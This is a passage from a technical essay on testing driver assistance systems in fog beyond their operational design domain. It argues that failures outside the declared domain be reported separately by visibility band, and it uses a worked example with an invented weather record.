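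Under the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, the driver remains responsible even when the system is working within its boundaries. But the driver may lack the information needed to act on that responsibility. NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. An assistance system that stays switched on outside its ODD therefore needs more testing there than the motorway function does, because it may keep steering in that fog for hours.

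### Discarding or reporting failures outside the ODD

One view is that testers should discard failures beyond the declared limits. The vehicle is not meant to drive in such conditions, and the results can distort an average, as they did in the 2019 rain and fog experiments. Publishing them could also put thorough testers at a disadvantage. A company that tests down to 30 m visibility will record more misses than one that stops at 150 m, and readers may conclude that its detector is worse. Developers might then focus on very thick fog while their systems still miss pedestrians in light haze.

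These are good reasons to keep the failures out of the in-domain score. Deleting them would be justified only if the vehicle never drove itself outside its ODD, which depends on the monitor. In the invented weather record, the MOR is below 150 m for 44 daylight hours a year. If the monitor failed to detect the fog for 2% of that time, a vehicle on the road for all 44 hours would drive itself outside its ODD for almost an hour a year. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles would cover about 70,000 km a year in fog that the developer had excluded from the ODD, before counting the handovers.

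Reporting the failures separately keeps the in-domain score meaningful and still shows what happens when the monitor is late or wrong. The tester should divide the results by the requirement that applies. For the motorway function, with the handover margin worked out above, the report could have three parts:

| MOR | Failures that count | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m or more | Missed pedestrians, unnecessary exits | None |
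| 50 to 150 m | Pedestrians missed within the stopping distance from the current speed, late or missed exits | Pedestrians missed farther away |
| Below 50 m | Missed exits | All missed pedestrians |

The tolerance for the monitor's error still applies around 150 m. The developer should set a maximum rate for every failure in the middle column before testing. The results in the last column need no pass mark, but a developer can use them to decide whether to attempt a wider ODD, and an investigator can use them after a crash.

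This format also makes it harder to hide a weakness by changing the declared limit, because misses that drop out of the first row still appear in lower rows.
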